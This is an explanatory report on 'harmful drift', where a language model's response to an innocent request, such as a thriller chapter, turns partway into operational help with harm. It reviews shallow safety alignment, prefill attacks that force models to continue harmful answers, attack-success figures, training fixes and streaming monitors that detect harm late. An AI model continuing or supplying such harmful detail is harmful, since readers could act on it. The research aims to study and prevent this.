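# Teaching language models to notice and correct harmful drift partway through a response

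## What it means for a response to drift into harm

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these assistants to decline requests for help with serious harm, and much of the work on their safety concerns whether they help or refuse when a user asks for something dangerous.

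A response drifts into harm when it begins well but partway through turns into material that a reader could use to hurt someone and that the user didn't ask for. This can happen even when the request is innocent, such as a request for a long story. Researchers want to detect the drift while the model is still writing, and to train models to correct it themselves.

### How a model writes

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it takes in the user's request and the prefix, which is the part of the response it has written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software around the model then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the end. The next step starts from a prefix that is one token longer. For a request x and a response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole response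 is therefore a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on text that the model produced. If the first page of a story puts an expert in front of a locked cabinet, a second page about how she opens it becomes more likely than it was when the request came in. The procedure also only adds text. A model can write that its last paragraph was a mistake, but the paragraph stays in the prefix and keeps influencing later tokens, and it usually stays on the user's screen as well. To make deletion possible, a developer must give the model a signal that means "delete" and write software that acts on it. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and those tokens also join the prefix.

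A check on the request can use only x, because it runs before the response exists. Because the model samples tokens at random, the same x can lead to many different responses, and the check has to give one verdict for all of them. At best, it can estimate how often similar requests lead to harmful responses. For a request to write a tense chapter about a poisoner, the chance is presumably small, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block a good deal of ordinary crime fiction.

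### What counts as drift

In this report, harmful drift occurs when a single response gradually moves from acceptable text to text that gives real help in causing harm, though nobody requested that help. "Real help" means operational detail, specific and accurate enough that somebody could act on it outside the text. The onset is the point at which the response first becomes harmful.

People easily confuse drift with cases where the user wants dangerous material, openly or behind a fictional frame, and the model supplies it. The resulting text can look exactly like the end of a drifted story, but the harm enters at a different point. A drifted response starts from a request the model was right to accept and becomes harmful as the model writes it. When the request itself is harmful, the model could, at least in principle, have prevented the harm by judging the request better.

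Conversations can also drift into harm over many turns, with each message asking for slightly more than the last. That problem is different because the user does some of the steering, and each new message gives the model a natural place to reconsider and decline. Within a single response, the model may write thousands of tokens without any new input to prompt it to reconsider.

Fiction can be dark without being harmful. A novel can be full of murder and torture without teaching readers anything they could use to hurt someone. A system that interrupts such a novel has raised a false alarm, and one that does so often will be useless to writers. Much of the difficulty in detecting drift comes from the fact that dark stories and practical help with causing harm tend to use the same vocabulary.

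### A thriller in four passages

Suppose a user asks for a tense chapter in which a retired pharmacist works out who poisoned her brother. The model writes it in four passages, outlined here with placeholders where a real response would have detail.

1. *Mood.* Rain runs down the shop window. She turns off the lights, sits in her brother's chair and looks at the glass he left on the table.
2. *A character's expertise.* She lifts the glass, smells it and puts it down. After thirty years behind the counter she knows what the police doctor missed.
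3. *General method.* She tells her nephew how it must have happened: somebody with access to medicines, a drink strong enough to cover the taste, a death that looked natural.
4. *Operational detail.* The nephew asks how, exactly. She tells him: [substance], [dose], [preparation], [way past the usual test].

The nephew's question follows from what his aunt has just told him, and her answer follows from his question. But the chapter did not need to spell out her answer. "She told him, and he wished he had not asked" would have served the plot as well or better.

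Most judges would probably place the onset in the fourth passage, but they could disagree about where in it. One might choose the name of the substance. Another might consider the name alone trivia and choose the dose instead. A toxicologist might notice that the dose is wrong and find no onset, since inaccurate instructions are not operational detail. A judge without that training could not tell that the dose is wrong.

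A stricter judge could go back to the third passage. Whether that is reasonable depends on the subject, because a level of detail that is fine for shoplifting is too much for a nerve agent. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for (OpenAI, 2025). The approved answer lists common methods but leaves out how to carry them out. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same document rules out any steps towards making or obtaining them.

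Hindsight also affects where the drift seems to begin. Someone who has read the whole chapter may say that the trouble began when the nephew's aunt explained the crime, but they would have let the first three passages through if they had seen only those. A monitor that works during writing always has to judge without seeing the rest. Researchers who measure onset have to settle these questions by some rule, and different rules give different numbers.

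### How often responses turn out worse than their prompts

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, by Hu, Wei and Atluri at Microsoft (2026), provides some evidence that harm can appear without a request. The study compared the severity of each prompt with the severity of the response. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 short English prompts covering four categories (sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence) and four levels of severity, from 0 for safe to 3 for high. The researchers sent 961 of the prompts to OpenAI's gpt-5.1 and the other 289 to its gpt-4, with no system prompt and with content filters off. Annotators then labelled prompts and responses independently on the same scale. Two annotators each labelled 571 of the records and resolved their disagreements with two further reviewers. One of the original annotators then labelled the rest.

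The models wrote their own responses from the first token, without an attack or a harmful opening inserted by the experimenters. This makes the work more relevant to unprompted drift than most research on correcting responses.

Taking the highest severity across the four categories, Hu and colleagues found that 61% of responses were less severe than their prompts, 36% were equally severe and 3.2% were more severe. Splitting their counts by the kind of prompt makes the picture clearer:

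| Prompt | Number | Response less severe | Equally severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 396 | not possible | 364 | 32 |
| Harmful (level 1 to 3) | 854 | 763 | 83 | 8 |
| All | 1,250 | 763 | 447 | 40 |

Most of the 36% that stayed level are therefore safe prompts with safe answers. The cases closest to drift are the 32 in which a safe prompt led to a response with some harmful content, about 8% of all safe prompts. Hu and colleagues call this unsolicited elaboration, and distinguish it from compliance escalation, in which the model answers a harmful prompt with a more harmful response. Of the 32 responses, 29 reached only the lowest harmful level, three reached the middle one, and none reached the top.

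These cases also show how many harmful responses a check on requests alone can miss. If a moderator had reviewed responses only when the prompt contained some harm, they would have read 854 responses and caught 109 of the 141 harmful ones. The other 32, or 23%, would have gone out unreviewed. Nearly seven in eight of the responses the moderator read would have been safe.

The study is suggestive evidence of drift, as defined above, at best. Each response was labeled as a whole, so the data cannot distinguish a response that gradually became graphic from one that was graphic from its first line. Half of the responses were also only 221 tokens or fewer, which leaves little room for a story to drift gradually.

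The severity scale is also a problem because it grades how explicit and detailed a text is about a theme, which is only loosely related to whether anyone could use the text to do harm. In one published example, the prompt is a single sentence saying that the thumbscrew is a torture instrument from early modern Europe. The model replied by describing how the device crushed fingers, and the annotators moved the pair from safe to medium. A museum label might contain much the same text. In an example of compliance escalation, the response that received the highest score consists largely of safety advice for people who use restraints during sex. Neither response gives useful operational detail, so the 8% very likely overstates how often a safe prompt led to real help with harm, at least in these four categories.

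The rates do not describe ordinary use either, because the annotators balanced the prompts by severity and more than two thirds were harmful. Of the 40 cases of escalation, 80% began from safe prompts, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 90%. Hu and colleagues call the 80% figure descriptive.

A second experiment in the same paper found a similar pattern, though its labels are less reliable. Six models answered 600 prompts from public test sets, and GPT-5 graded the responses. The share of responses graded more severe than their prompts ranged from 3.5% for gpt-4.1 to 9.7% for grok-4. On safe prompts, GPT-5 marked between 6.3% and 14% of responses as containing something harmful, though some of these were accurate historical or educational content that it had scored as violence.

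That weakness in the grader matters for anything that relies on automatic judgement of responses. When Hu and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts with the human labels, it caught 92% of the harmful labels on prompts, and 82% of its flags were correct. On responses, it caught 48%, and 23% of its flags were correct. Part of the drop occurs because harmful responses are rare, so even a small error rate on safe ones produces more false flags than correct ones. But close to half of the errors involved educational or explanatory framing, and nearly as many came from alarming words in harmless text, both of which are common in a long thriller.

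### What developers ask of their models

Developers have published their own answers on when dark content becomes usable for harm, and OpenAI's is the more rule-like. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to give "detailed, actionable steps" for illicit or dangerous activities, even for historical or informational purposes. A model may explain in general terms what methamphetamine is and what it contains, but may not give quantities, temperatures or durations. The one exception is for limited work on text the user supplied, such as translating it, and even then the model may not fill in missing parts. A looser rule permits gore and erotica in artistic and other suitable contexts.

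Together, these rules mean that a fictional frame can excuse a dark theme but not instructions. In the thriller, the description of the dead brother is acceptable however grim it is, but the fourth passage is unacceptable no matter who speaks the lines. A disclaimer would not make it acceptable either. OpenAI marked one response as a violation even though it disowned an extremist group before supplying a recruitment pamphlet for the group.

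Another part of the 2025 document bases the model's response on what the user appears to want. A model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but refuse the same calculation to someone who has announced a plan to build one. Such rules don't protect against drift, because in those cases the user has neither announced nor wanted anything harmful, so only a rule about the output itself applies.

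OpenAI has since revised the Spec and published the current version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this version groups its guidance under five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm in the Spec means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the current version similar to an earlier one in philosophy and in practice, with the red-line principles unchanged. The 2025 line between theme and instructions therefore probably still holds.

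Anthropic puts more weight on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says the company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It keeps firm rules for situations where, for example, errors would be so serious that predictability matters most. It also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that the risk of excessive caution is just as real as the risk of harm. Applying these general principles to fiction takes some inference. For the thriller, they seem to call for writing the chapter, including the poisoner, and for noticing without a specific rule that the dose adds danger but nothing to the story. A model that refused to write the whole chapter would also fail by this standard.

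Both companies say that their models fall short of these documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons, including that training can never cover every situation and that a model may generalize from its training in unintended ways. Both could plausibly cause drift. Even if a developer's rules forbid working recipes in stories, a model that refuses to give a recipe when a user asks for it may still write it on page nine of a novel.

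### Training methods and possible corrections

Closing that gap takes further training, and researchers often use three basic methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they use pairs of responses to the same request and raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

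Whatever the method, the developer has to decide what the model should do once a response has started to go wrong. There are four main possibilities.

The model's simplest option is to stop, which leaves the user with a chapter that breaks off mid-scene and whatever part of the fourth passage has already appeared on the screen.

A restart discards the whole response and begins again from the request. This removes the harmful text, if the software actually deletes it, but it also removes details such as the rain and the brother's chair. The second attempt may also drift in the same way as the first.

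Deleting a passage is more precise than restarting. The model marks the harmful stretch for removal and continues from the last acceptable sentence, so the nephew still asks his question but gets a different answer. To do this, the model must correctly judge where the harmful stretch began, a point on which people can disagree. Restarting and deleting are both forms of backtracking, a trained behaviour in which the model marks some or all of its text for removal and then continues writing.

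Redirection leaves the earlier text in place and changes what comes next, as when the pharmacist starts to explain, sees her nephew's face and changes the subject. Its aim is close to that of safe-completion training, which rewards a model for being as helpful as it can while keeping its output safe. Redirection may be the best of the four options for a model that changes course at the end of the third passage, since the user gets a complete chapter and doesn't notice the change. But if the model has already written the dose, redirection doesn't remove it.

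## Why models tend to continue harmful text once it has begun

To stop, delete or redirect partway through a response, a model has to write something that the text so far makes unlikely. Ordinary safety training seems to help little with this, because much of its effect falls on the first few tokens, where a model either refuses or starts to comply. After that, the model predicts text much as it did before the training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) named this pattern shallow safety alignment, and other researchers have since tried to explain it. Nearly all of the evidence comes from responses to harmful requests, so it applies only indirectly to a story that turns harmful after several pages.

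### Safety training and the first few tokens

Developers build a chat assistant by first training a base model to predict ordinary text, then training it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Researchers call the result an aligned model. Qi and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions of two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B.

Given 330 harmful instructions, the aligned Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Forcing a refusal at the start of the response also made the base models, which had no safety training, much less harmful. The Llama base model normally gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base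 models learn from ordinary writing that text opening with an apology rarely goes on to comply. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few tokens of its responses.

To see whether real safety training had worked this way, Qi and colleagues compared the models one position at a time. They took harmful answers to the same 330 instructions, which a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards had written. At each position they gave both models the instruction and the answer so far, and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

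D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log [P(v) / Q(v)]

Here P is the aligned model's distribution, Q is the base model's, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match, and it grows when the aligned model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. Suppose there are only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the refusal token has a probability of 95% under the aligned model and 5% under the base model, the divergence is about 2.65, using natural logarithms. If those probabilities are 55% and 50%, it is about 0.005.

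For both pairs of models, the KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once the prefix contained the start of a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions were close to the base model's. A low value is easier to interpret than a high one. KL divergence counts every difference between two models, including differences in tone and punctuation, so a high value at position 200 would not show that the model had become safer there.

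The aligned Llama model's behavior was consistent with these measurements. It gave no harmful responses to the 330 instructions when it wrote its own opening. In a prefill test, where it had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of its responses were harmful. The share was 51.5% after ten tokens, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty, so most of the increase came within the first five tokens. Even after forty, the model avoided a harmful response 43% of the time.

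Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what models encounter in training. People who write SFT examples don't write answers that start giving bomb-making instructions and then turn into refusals. In RL, once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for the scoring system to penalize. Preference data may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a separate group, Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found that the difference between preferred and rejected responses often lies in the early tokens.

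The same pattern has appeared in a model newer than Llama-2. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B with a copy that also received safety instructions. Across 500 harmful requests, the gap between their predictions peaked within the first ten response tokens and faded after the thirtieth. This shows where safety instructions change the model's predictions, which may not be where training changed them. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described shallow alignment as the known state of current models.

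### Predictable text and weak gradients

One explanation starts from models' tendency to keep going in whatever direction a response has taken. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call this autoregressive consistency, because models write token by token. A response that begins as a refusal or a harmful answer tends to remain one. They argue that this makes late tokens so predictable that training has almost nothing left to change there.

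Some arithmetic shows why predictability matters. Training changes a model's weights in small steps that reduce a loss, and the gradient gives the direction and strength of each step. In SFT, the loss for one token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token in the example. The model computes p from scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. If z_y is the logit of the token in the example, then

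loss = −log p = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_v)

∂loss / ∂z_y = p − 1

The gradient on that token's logit therefore has size 1 − p. A token the model gave a probability of 0.1 produces a gradient of 0.9, and a token at 0.99 produces a gradient of 0.01, ninety times smaller. When a base model trains on a refusal, it gives "I cannot" a low probability, so those words produce large gradients. Most of the text that follows is predictable after "I cannot", so it produces small ones.

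Lyu and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that for any ε > 0, there is a position after which the base model gives each next token in the training examples a probability above 1 − ε, whether the example is a refusal or a harmful response. They prove that these late predictions are then only weakly sensitive to changes in the weights, by at most a constant times √(2ε). One training step therefore barely changes the late predictions, and because the tokens remain almost as predictable as before, the same reasoning applies to the next step. After a fixed number of steps of SFT or DPO, the late predictions are still within a chosen distance of the base model's.

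The proof also limits how sharply the model's outputs can change with its weights, and it caps the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The cap shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the theorem covers only training that moves the weights a limited total distance. The proof further assumes that training succeeds at the first few tokens.

A bigger difficulty is that real text is much less predictable than the theorem requires. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to successive tokens in refusals and harmful responses to 256 harmful instructions. The averages rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at around 0.5. The researchers take this as support for a "soft" version of their assumption, and reasonably point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended language, where many wordings would do equally well. But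 if the average probability is 0.5, the average gradient on the observed token's logit is also 0.5, more than half its size at a probability of 0.1. There are also far more late tokens than early ones. Five opening tokens with gradients of 0.9 add up to 4.5, while 200 later tokens with gradients of 0.5 add up to 100. Gradients from different tokens can cancel out, so these sums are only a rough guide, but they don't suggest that the training signal from late tokens has nearly vanished.

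The arithmetic also leaves out the choice of training examples. The size 1 − p depends on which token the example contains, and only indirectly on its position. If a model, forty tokens into a harmful answer, gives the next harmful token a probability of 0.99, any token that would begin a refusal has a probability of at most 0.01. A training example that switches to a refusal at that point therefore produces a gradient of at least 0.99 on the refusal's first token. Training can thus reach late positions if the examples change course there, which is why examples of recovery from a harmful start can work. Qi and colleagues had pointed out that ordinary SFT data doesn't contain such examples.

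DPO is a less clear case because its training data does include harmful responses, as the rejected half of each pair. It pushes down the probability of their tokens, but the push on a token's own logit again scales with 1 − p. A harmful token with probability 0.99 therefore gets only a weak push, even though this is where the model is most likely to continue the harmful text. This calculation also covers only the logits, while the model uses the same weights at every position. A training step that makes "I cannot" more likely at the start of a response can therefore change predictions hundreds of tokens later, and that change may help or hurt.

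If consistency is the underlying problem, a safe opening should give limited protection against harm that begins later. Lyu and colleagues tested this with two aligned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. When harmful text appeared partway through a response that had begun as a refusal, the attack success rate was above 75% for both. The experimenters supplied that text, and every request was harmful. The scoring was also crude. It counted a response as harmful whenever the next 50 tokens contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so a response that changed the subject without apologizing would have counted as harmful. Still, this test is closer to drift than an ordinary prefill test because the harmful text came after a safe beginning.

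### Incomplete learning

An earlier explanation gives more weight to token position. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that safety training starts to change a model's preferences throughout a response but completes the change only near the beginning. One reason they give is that early tokens have short chains of computation behind them and so receive a strong, direct signal, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through a long context. The other is that early tokens influence every later prediction, so they collect gradients from many parts of the loss, while the last token collects them only from its own part.

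Bach and colleagues argue this informally but don't prove it. Their explanation also differs from the consistency account in a way researchers could test. If predictability is the cause, a surprising token should produce a strong gradient anywhere in the response, but if position is the cause, the gradient should still be weak late in the response. Predictability more easily explains why models can learn from recovery examples.

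Fu and colleagues describe nearly the opposite problem with SFT. The SFT loss weights all positions equally, and they argue that this spreads the gradient over the whole response without giving special attention to the early tokens, where the model decides whether to comply. The two descriptions don't quite contradict each other, because equally weighted terms can still produce gradients of very different sizes. But Fu and colleagues base their view on the form of the loss and on the gap that remained between models after training. Measuring gradient sizes directly along real training examples would be more convincing than either argument.

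The measurements by Bach and colleagues confirm the pattern. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. But all of the explanations predict such a fall, so it isn't evidence for one over another.

Their more distinctive evidence is a count of what they call base-favoured tokens, which the base model rates as more likely than the aligned model does. At the first few positions, they counted about 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. From around the fifteenth position, the counts were 35 and 25. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting or common words. Any two models that assign different probabilities will have such tokens, because each model's probabilities add up to one. The counts were highest at the start, where training had changed the model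 most. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 aligned model, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety training.

Bach and colleagues then penalized these tokens during generation, and the attack success rate in a short prefill test dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%. However, the penalty also pushed the model far from its base version at every position, to a divergence of between 6 and 10. The result shows that such a large push can stop harmful continuations, but not that weak gradients caused them.

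### A change in the order of training

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that changing the order of training examples, together with how DPO keeps track of progress, made a considerable difference. They used three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters without their built-in safeguards, so the models had to learn safe behaviour from the new training. The result suggests that ordinary training can reach late positions in a response, since the order of examples should matter little if it couldn't.

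For each pair of responses, the researchers checked whether the untrained model's answer was closer to the safe response or the unsafe one. They used this to sort the pairs from easy to hard, then trained in three stages, gradually adding harder pairs within each stage. DPO normally measures how far a model has moved from a fixed reference model, but here the newly trained model became the reference at the start of each stage. They compared this method with standard DPO on the same data in random order.

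To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe responses and calculated how much training had lowered the probability of each token:

δ(t) = log p_before(y_t) − log p_after(y_t)

This is more informative than KL divergence for the purpose, because it records whether the unsafe token in particular became less likely. Averaged over positions 20 to 100 and over the three models, the suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. In natural logarithms, that means a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum. The attack success rate in prefill tests fell as well:

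| Model | Standard DPO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% | 15.3% |

This is good evidence that the strength of safety training deep in a response depends on the method, but weaker evidence that the curriculum shifted the effect towards later tokens, because total suppression over all positions also rose about threefold. The curriculum seems to have strengthened the effect everywhere by a similar factor. Part of the reason may be the changing reference model, which lets a model move further from its starting point than standard DPO would. The depth measurement compared only the full method with standard DPO, so it can't separate the effect of the changing reference from that of the order of the examples.

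Standard DPO produced a 27-fold reduction at positions 20 to 100, yet the same models still gave harmful responses in between a third and three fifths of the prefill tests. Single-token measurements are an imperfect guide to what a model will write, because a particular token can become much less likely while another harmful wording takes its place.

Other methods change the depth profile too. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models, reports that KL divergence stays high along responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. That is encouraging, though KL divergence doesn't show what kind of change took place. *ShallowDefend* trains the model to write an explicit assessment before it commits to a decision. The divergence spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. This design may work well for harmful requests, but the assessment would presumably approve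 the request for the pharmacist's chapter, and the effect of the training would be gone long before the nephew asked his question.

### From harmful requests to drifting stories

All of these experiments on shallow alignment use harmful requests that the model should refuse from the first token. In the thriller example, by contrast, the model is right to begin the chapter and to continue at least until the aunt starts explaining the crime. If safety training mostly teaches models how to open a response to a bad request, it helps little here even when it works perfectly.

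Qi and colleagues compared models over the course of direct answers to harmful instructions. The context at the hundredth token of such an answer is very different from the context at the thousandth token of a story, so their measurements don't show that the fourth passage comes from something close to the base model, with the safety training no longer active. Even if it did, that would not necessarily be dangerous. A base model continues a thriller the way thrillers usually continue, and few published thrillers contain a working recipe. Consistency also favours safety much of the time, since a harmless opening makes a harmless continuation more likely.

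The theorem about vanishing gradients applies even less well to fiction. It requires text in which each next token is nearly certain, and fiction is among the least predictable kinds of writing. A looser consistency of subject, voice and plot might carry over. The nephew's question makes an answer likely, but not any particular wording of it. This seems a plausible account of how a story gradually becomes harmful, but nobody has derived it from the mathematics of late gradients.

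Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a theory that applies more directly to stories. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first t tokens. When a user asks for bomb-making instructions, h_t drops towards zero once the model has written "I cannot", or jumps if it begins to comply. In either case, h_t hardly changes afterwards. Young proves that when training aims to reduce expected harm, the gradient at each position depends on how much the choice of token there affects h_t. The gradient is zero beyond the point where the harm is settled, which Young calls the harm horizon.

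In the thriller, the expected harm stays low while the story describes the rain, rises when the nephew asks how, and is settled only as the aunt answers. The harm horizon is therefore late, and by the same mathematics the tokens around her answer would receive a training signal. On this theory, a model could learn from its own stories that drift into harm, if its training included them and the scoring system recognized the harm.

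Both conditions may be hard to meet. In Young's analysis, the signal summed over all positions equals the variance of the harm score. If harm is either present or absent and occurs in a share q of responses, that variance is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when half of the responses are harmful but only 0.0099 when one in a hundred is. Young's upper limit on the gradient grows with the square root of the signal, so it is about one-fifth as large in the rarer case. Young also treats the harm score as known and correct, but the automatic grader in Hu and colleagues' study missed about half of the harmful responses.

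Prefill tests are probably most useful for predicting what a model will do once harmful text has begun. If the aunt has already named the substance, they give some reason to expect the model to give the dose next. But the comparison could mislead in either direction. In a prefill test the user has asked for the harmful material, which makes the model more likely to supply it, while in the story only the nephew asks for a dose. A harmful request also gives the model a reason to refuse, whereas the only warning in the story is in the text the model has written. Recognizing that warning may not be the main obstacle, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found strong signs of harm in models' internal states deep into a response.

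These results are much weaker evidence about why the aunt names the substance in the first place. Researchers could study that by repeating the position-by-position comparison on model-written stories that drifted on their own, counting positions from where the harm begins instead of from the first token. They would need a collection of such stories and a reliable way to decide where each one turned harmful.

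## How drift in a long response is measured

No such collection seems to exist for long fiction, but researchers have many other tests of harmful responses. These differ mainly in who supplies the harmful text.

### Where the harmful text comes from

Most safety tests give the model a harmful request, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the response is harmful. This measures how often the model complies, but it reveals little about drift, because the model has a reason to refuse before it writes anything.

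In a prefill test, the experimenters write the start of the harmful answer. They can vary its length and see whether the model still recovers, as Qi and colleagues did. But the test can't show how often the model would have started an answer that way on its own.

Experimenters can also insert a violation into safe text, so they know exactly where the harm begins and can easily measure how quickly a monitor reacts. However, a sudden change of tone or subject may give the insertion away, whereas a drifting story leads up to its harmful passage over several pages. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) mixed harmful and harmless sentences from existing datasets into long prompts, and acknowledges that the results lack natural coherence. Models became worse at picking out the harmful sentences in longer, mixed texts. These sentences contained hateful, offensive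 or toxic language, not operational detail.

In a related test, the user supplies harmful material and asks the model to perform a harmless task with it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports an average harmful-response rate of 32.5% for story writing, but only 7.1% for writing about a topic, where models relied more on their own knowledge. Most of the harmful responses stayed close to what the user had supplied, which suggests that in those cases the models carried over harmful material rather than introducing it.

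To measure how often drift happens, researchers need to give a model harmless requests, let it write every token of the response, and check the response for harmful text. The closest published example is the study by Hu and colleagues, who define "drift" as any harmful response to a safe prompt. They break these cases down by one category of harm at a time, so a hateful prompt counts as safe when the category is violence. The responses were also short and labelled only as a whole.

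There appears to be no public benchmark of unprompted drift in long fiction, and creative writing benchmarks are not a substitute. *HoWToBench* (2026) uses judges to grade fiction on qualities such as plot and character, but its safety rule gives the lowest score to violent, bloody or horrifying content as well as to content that induces murder. A grim thriller could therefore get the same score as a thriller that contains a working recipe for something dangerous.

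The rarity of drift may be part of the reason. If one harmless story request in 1,000 led to operational detail, a test with 1,000 stories would have a 37% chance of finding no cases, and researchers would need about 3,000 stories for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 4,000 tokens each, those stories would add up to 12 million tokens to judge, whereas a prefill test produces a case every time.

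### Measurements on a 4,000-token story

Suppose a model stretches the pharmacist's chapter to 4,000 tokens. The first 2,200 establish the mood and the aunt's expertise, and her general explanation runs to token 2,929. From token 2,930 to token 3,179, she answers her nephew's question with operational detail. The rest is a harmless ending. A streaming monitor, a classifier that scores a response repeatedly while the model writes it, checks the story every 100 tokens, or 40 times in all. It only records its alarms, so the model finishes the story.

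Let h_t be 1 if token t belongs to a passage of operational detail and 0 if it doesn't. The onset is the first harmful token:

o = min{t : h_t = 1} = 2,930

At the check after token 3,000, the monitor has seen 71 tokens of the answer and raises no alarm. It raises one at the next check. The first alarm is therefore at a = 3,100, and the detection delay is

d = a − o = 170 tokens

A negative delay means the alarm came before the onset. The alarm may have been a useful warning, or it may have been a false positive on an earlier scene in a story that happened to drift later.

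The number of harmful tokens released before intervention also depends on the software. If r is the last token on the user's screen when the system steps in, then

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + h_r

If the software shows each token as soon as the model writes it, r is 3,100 and H is 171. If it holds back each block of 100 tokens until the monitor has checked it, r is 3,000 and H is 71. A smaller H is better, other things being equal, but 71 tokens are still enough to name a substance and a dose.

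To measure the recovery rate at depth t, researchers give the model the first t tokens and sample m continuations:

R(t) = (continuations that stop giving operational detail) / m

They also need a deadline, such as the next 50 tokens. Without one, almost every story would count as a recovery, since this one leaves the subject at token 3,180 without any correction. Suppose 9 of 20 continuations (45%) recover from depth 2,950 and 4 of 20 (20%) from depth 3,050. The 95% confidence intervals run from 26% to 66% and from 8% to 42%, so 20 samples at each depth are too few to show whether the recovery rate declines.

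Severity describes how much help the text gives. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a rubric called StrongREJECT, which tells the judge to imagine being a malicious user and to grade the response from 1 to 5. A 5 requires specific, detailed and correct information that fully satisfies the request. This comes close to the definition of operational detail, but the rubric compares the response with a forbidden request, and the user who wanted a thriller made none. Researchers could instead grade each passage j by what a malicious reader could get from it, and take the highest grade:

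S = max s_j

If the four passages score 1, 1, 2 and 4 and the ending scores 1, the severity is 4. An average weighted by length would be about 1.4, because the 250 dangerous tokens are a small part of a long, mostly harmless story.

The last quantity is the safety of the text after correction:

C = (corrected stories with no operational detail left) / m

Suppose the system deletes everything from token 2,930 onwards and the model writes 20 separate continuations from there. If the aunt gives the dose again in four of them, C is 80%. If the model instead redirects the story after token 3,100 and deletes nothing, all 20 stories still contain 171 harmful tokens and C is 0%. A study that scored only the text after token 3,100 could report 100% for the same stories.

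Published studies often measure timing from the start of the response instead of from the onset of drift. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines detection delay as the fraction of a sequence that the model has produced when a correct alarm comes. For the pharmacist's chapter, that is 3,100/4,000, or 78%. If another 4,000-token response were harmful from its first token and the monitor raised an alarm at token 171, the delay would be 4%, although the monitor was equally slow in both cases. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the average position of the sentence where a monitor first detects harm, which has the same limitation. These measures work well when harm starts immediately, but for late drift they depend on both the monitor's speed and where the drift began.

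Scores for whole responses don't measure when a problem is detected. A common one is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad response scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show that a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise its alarm late. They studied models that get stuck in a loop until they run out of tokens, which is a different failure from harm but also has an onset. On Apertus-8B, a rule that raised an alarm only when a response reached the length limit had an AUROC of 0.999, but its median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the loop began.

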